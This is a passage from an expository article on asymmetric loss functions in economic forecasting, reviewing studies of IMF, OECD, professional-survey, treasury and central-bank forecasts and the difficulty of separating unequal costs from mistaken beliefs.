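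Zellner applied the idea to Victor Zarnowitz's 1985 study of US survey forecasts. Almost all the forecasters had underestimated inflation, and most had overestimated real growth. In Zellner's formula, this suggests a positive *a* for inflation and a negative *a* for growth. The forecasters would then have considered it worse to overestimate inflation than to underestimate it, and the reverse for growth.

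Zellner cautioned that the period might have been unusual, which is a serious possibility. Oil shocks in the 1970s raised prices and cut output together, so forecasters with symmetric loss and sensible beliefs could have made the same two errors.

### Deficit forecasts by the IMF and the OECD

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, developed a more general method. They assumed that a forecaster's loss is α|error|^p when the forecast is too low and (1 − α)|error|^p when it is too high. This is the unequal linear loss when p = 1 and unequal squared error when p = 2, and either loss is symmetric when α = 1/2.

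Under the linear loss, the best forecast is the α-quantile, so optimal forecasts are too high a fraction α of the time. The share of forecasts that were too high is therefore an estimate of α. Under the squared loss, the estimate is the share of total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high.

Elliott and colleagues applied this to budget forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the G7 countries and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for four of them. Each series had about 20 annual forecasts of the budget balance, as a percentage of GDP, for the current year and about 20 for the year ahead. A forecast that is too low predicts too large a deficit.

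The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were too low in 15 or 17 years out of 20. The estimates of α are therefore 0.25 or 0.15, which would mean that the forecaster's loss from predicting too small a deficit was three to six times the loss from predicting one too large. The estimate is exactly 0.5 for France and 0.65 for Canada, where the IMF tended to be too optimistic.

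As with Zellner's estimate, some value of α fits any record, so fitting α alone cannot show that a forecaster is irrational. Elliott and colleagues tested rationality by adding information available at the time of the forecasts, such as the previous year's error. An optimal forecaster with α = 0.25 should be too high a quarter of the time, whatever the previous year's error was. If the forecasts are too high 10% of the time after some errors and 40% after others, no single α fits, and the forecaster has probably misused information.

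They ran the test with four sets of such information. When they imposed equal costs, they rejected rationality at the 5% level in 36 of 88 tests under the linear loss and 40 of 88 under squared error. When they let the data choose α, only 66 tests were possible, because one of the four sets held no information beyond the errors themselves. They rejected rationality in 7 of the 66 under each loss, which is still about twice the number expected by chance. Those rejections were all for year-ahead forecasts, mainly for the United Kingdom and France.

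A low rejection rate is also weak evidence of rationality when each series has only 20 forecasts. Suppose five forecasts in a series were too high, one from the ten years that followed a pleasant surprise and four from the other ten. The shares are 10% and 40%, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

Artis and Marcellino had earlier studied the same data, also allowing for asymmetric loss, and still rejected efficiency for the IMF's forecasts of five countries. Elliott and colleagues argue that the standard errors in that study did not account for the uncertainty in the estimated asymmetry, which matters in such small samples.

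### Professional forecasts of US output

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) later studied individual forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions since 1968. In the survey, 108 participants had forecast nominal output growth in at least 20 quarters. Growth exceeded their forecasts by an average of 0.60 percentage points at an annual rate, and 90 of the 108 underpredicted it on average.

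The conventional test of rationality regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. It rejected rationality at the 5% level for 29 of the 108 forecasters, when chance would produce about five rejections. But the test assumes squared error. Under the unequal squared loss, the average error of an optimal forecaster is −(1 − 2α) times the average absolute error. If α = 0.4 and the average absolute error is 3 points, the forecasts should therefore be too low by 0.6 points on average.

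Elliott and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven sets of background information. Assuming symmetric loss, they rejected rationality for 19 to 56 forecasters, depending on the set. When they let α vary, the number fell to about five for most sets, but was higher when the information included the latest change in the forecast.

Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, errors on the high side count one and a half times as much as errors on the low side. The estate agent's stated costs have almost the same ratio, so asymmetry of this size seems believable. If the estimates had been close to zero, the explanation would have needed implausibly unequal costs.

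The conventional test may also fail to detect an inefficiency of 3.5 standard errors if a forecaster misuses information in a way that offsets the bias from asymmetric loss. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the flexible test is unlikely to detect poor use of information in records this short.

### Later records from treasuries and central banks

Chatagny and Siliverstovs (2013) studied tax revenue forecasts for 26 Swiss cantons from 1944 to 2010 and found asymmetric loss in a majority of them. For US states, *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias* (2006) confirms that forecasters tend to underestimate revenue because overestimates bring them a greater loss. A treasury that overestimates revenue has to cut spending or borrow, while one that underestimates it ends the year with a surplus.

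The motive is less clear for growth forecasts. Japan's government forecast real growth of 1.3% for fiscal 2026, when the country's potential growth rate was about 0.5%. Morikawa, in *Issues That Tend to be Overlooked in Growth Strategies*, notes that government forecasts generally run too high, even in normal times. A government might prefer an optimistic outlook, but Tsuchiya (2016), in *Assessing macroeconomic forecasts for Japan under an asymmetric loss function*, found that government, IMF and private forecasts made 15 months ahead were all too high. These forecasters presumably have different loss functions, so their common bias may reflect a shared belief about the Japanese economy. At three months ahead their biases differed, which fits different loss functions better.

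Central banks' forecasts are harder to interpret because the banks also influence the outcome. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2021), in *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*, examined five central banks' projections of their own interest rates. For longer-term projections, they estimated that the banks treated a projection that was too high as twice as bad as one that was too low by the same amount, which corresponds to α = 1/3.

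A single α cannot explain the inflation forecasts of the Bank of Korea. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target*, compared the bank's half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024 with the outcomes. Forecasts one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below the bank's target and too low when it was above. The bank's forecasts of growth and unemployment showed no similar bias.

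Seong and Lee divided the forecast record by whether inflation was below the target when each forecast was made. If they had divided it by the later outcome, even an optimal forecaster would have seemed biased towards the target, because nobody fully predicts unusually high or low inflation.

A forecaster with a fixed α and correct beliefs is always biased in the same direction. The Korean pattern could arise if the bank is overconfident that inflation will return to target quickly, or if it publishes forecasts near the target to steer the public's expectations. Seong and Lee also reduced the forecasts' root mean squared error by using the bank's past errors to predict the next one, so the forecasts were not the best available under squared error. This result does not show which explanation is right.

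Earlier studies of the same bank reached different conclusions. One from 2011, which Seong and Lee cite, found its inflation forecasts unbiased and efficient. Ahn and Tsuchiya, in *Asymmetric Loss and the Rationality of Inflation Forecasts*, found asymmetric loss and support for rationality in the forecasts of both the bank and South Korean consumers. A method that estimates a single α for the whole period can miss a bias that changes direction, because the high and low errors partly cancel.

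Seong and Lee report that a 2025 study by Granziera and colleagues found the same pattern in the European Central Bank's forecasts as in the Korean ones. They also cite a 2008 study by Capistrán, who concluded that the US Federal Reserve regarded underestimating inflation as worse than overestimating it.

In *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Wang and Lee (2014) re-estimated α over successive periods for the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts and for the survey. Both the size and the direction of the asymmetry changed over time. Forecasters' loss functions may have changed, but the estimates may also reflect runs of economic surprises. If inflation keeps rising unexpectedly, most forecasts will be too low and the estimate of α will fall, even if forecasters' loss functions stay the same.

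Given this uncertainty, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends evaluating central bank forecasts with methods that still work if the assumed loss is wrong. It finds that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, despite large recent errors, were significantly more accurate than simple time-series benchmarks and about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

### Unequal costs or wrong beliefs

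Suppose the correct predictive distribution for inflation is normal, with mean 3% and variance 2. A forecaster who knows this and has linex loss with a = 0.5 reports 3 − 0.5 × 2/2 = 2.5%. Another forecaster has squared-error loss but wrongly believes that the mean is 2.5%, and so also reports 2.5%. If this happens every year, the two will have identical errors, so we cannot tell from past errors, however many we have, which forecaster has linex loss and which has the wrong mean.

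An unbiased record is also ambiguous, because a forecaster with QLIKE loss penalises over- and under-prediction unequally but still reports the mean, and so would look like someone who penalises them equally. Grolmusz, in a thesis chapter written with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, describes a serious identification problem in the method of Elliott and colleagues, in which the data may not determine α.

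If both forecasters also report their full distributions, a researcher can tell them apart. The first reports a distribution centred on 3% and a point forecast of 2.5%. From the half-point gap and the variance of 2, the researcher can calculate that a = 0.5 before seeing any outcomes. The second reports a distribution centred on 2.5%, and comparing it with outcomes will eventually show that it is too low. The researcher can therefore study a forecaster's loss function by comparing the point forecast with the distribution, and the forecaster's beliefs by comparing the distribution with the outcomes.

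This depends on forecasters basing their point forecasts and distributions on the same beliefs. The ECB's special survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. More than half of the respondents determined their point forecasts of inflation and unemployment jointly, but only 24% did so for their distributions. On average, respondents said their distributions were 75% judgement, and only two of the 41 routinely checked how accurate those distributions were. A gap between a point forecast and a distribution may therefore arise because forecasters use separate procedures to produce them. Reported probabilities can also be distorted if a dollar is worth more to the forecaster in some outcomes than in others, because choices reveal only the product of prior and loss.

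Information about forecasters' payoffs would also help. Elliott and colleagues used workplace, which the Livingston survey records, as a rough proxy. They expected academics to have less reason for bias than economists in industry, whose employers may lose more from excess stock than from running out. The academics' estimates of α were closer to 1/2. At the 10% level, they rejected the combination of rationality and symmetric loss for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry economists and 6 of the 15 banking economists. These groups are too small to settle whether payoffs explain the differences, and economists at banks and universities may also hold different beliefs.

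Elliott and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner in which commercial interest rate forecasts did very poorly on squared error but very well at predicting the direction of change. Predicting the direction mattered more than low squared error for profits from simple trading strategies.

A change in payoffs would be stronger evidence than a comparison between groups. Suppose a state stopped blaming its forecasters for revenue shortfalls. If their point forecasts then rose while their reported distributions stayed the same, unequal costs would be the likely cause of the earlier bias. Elliott and colleagues call for data on how much errors of each sign and size cost forecasters. Cain and Janssen collected such data from the estate agent but did not compare the stated costs with valuations the agent had given to clients.
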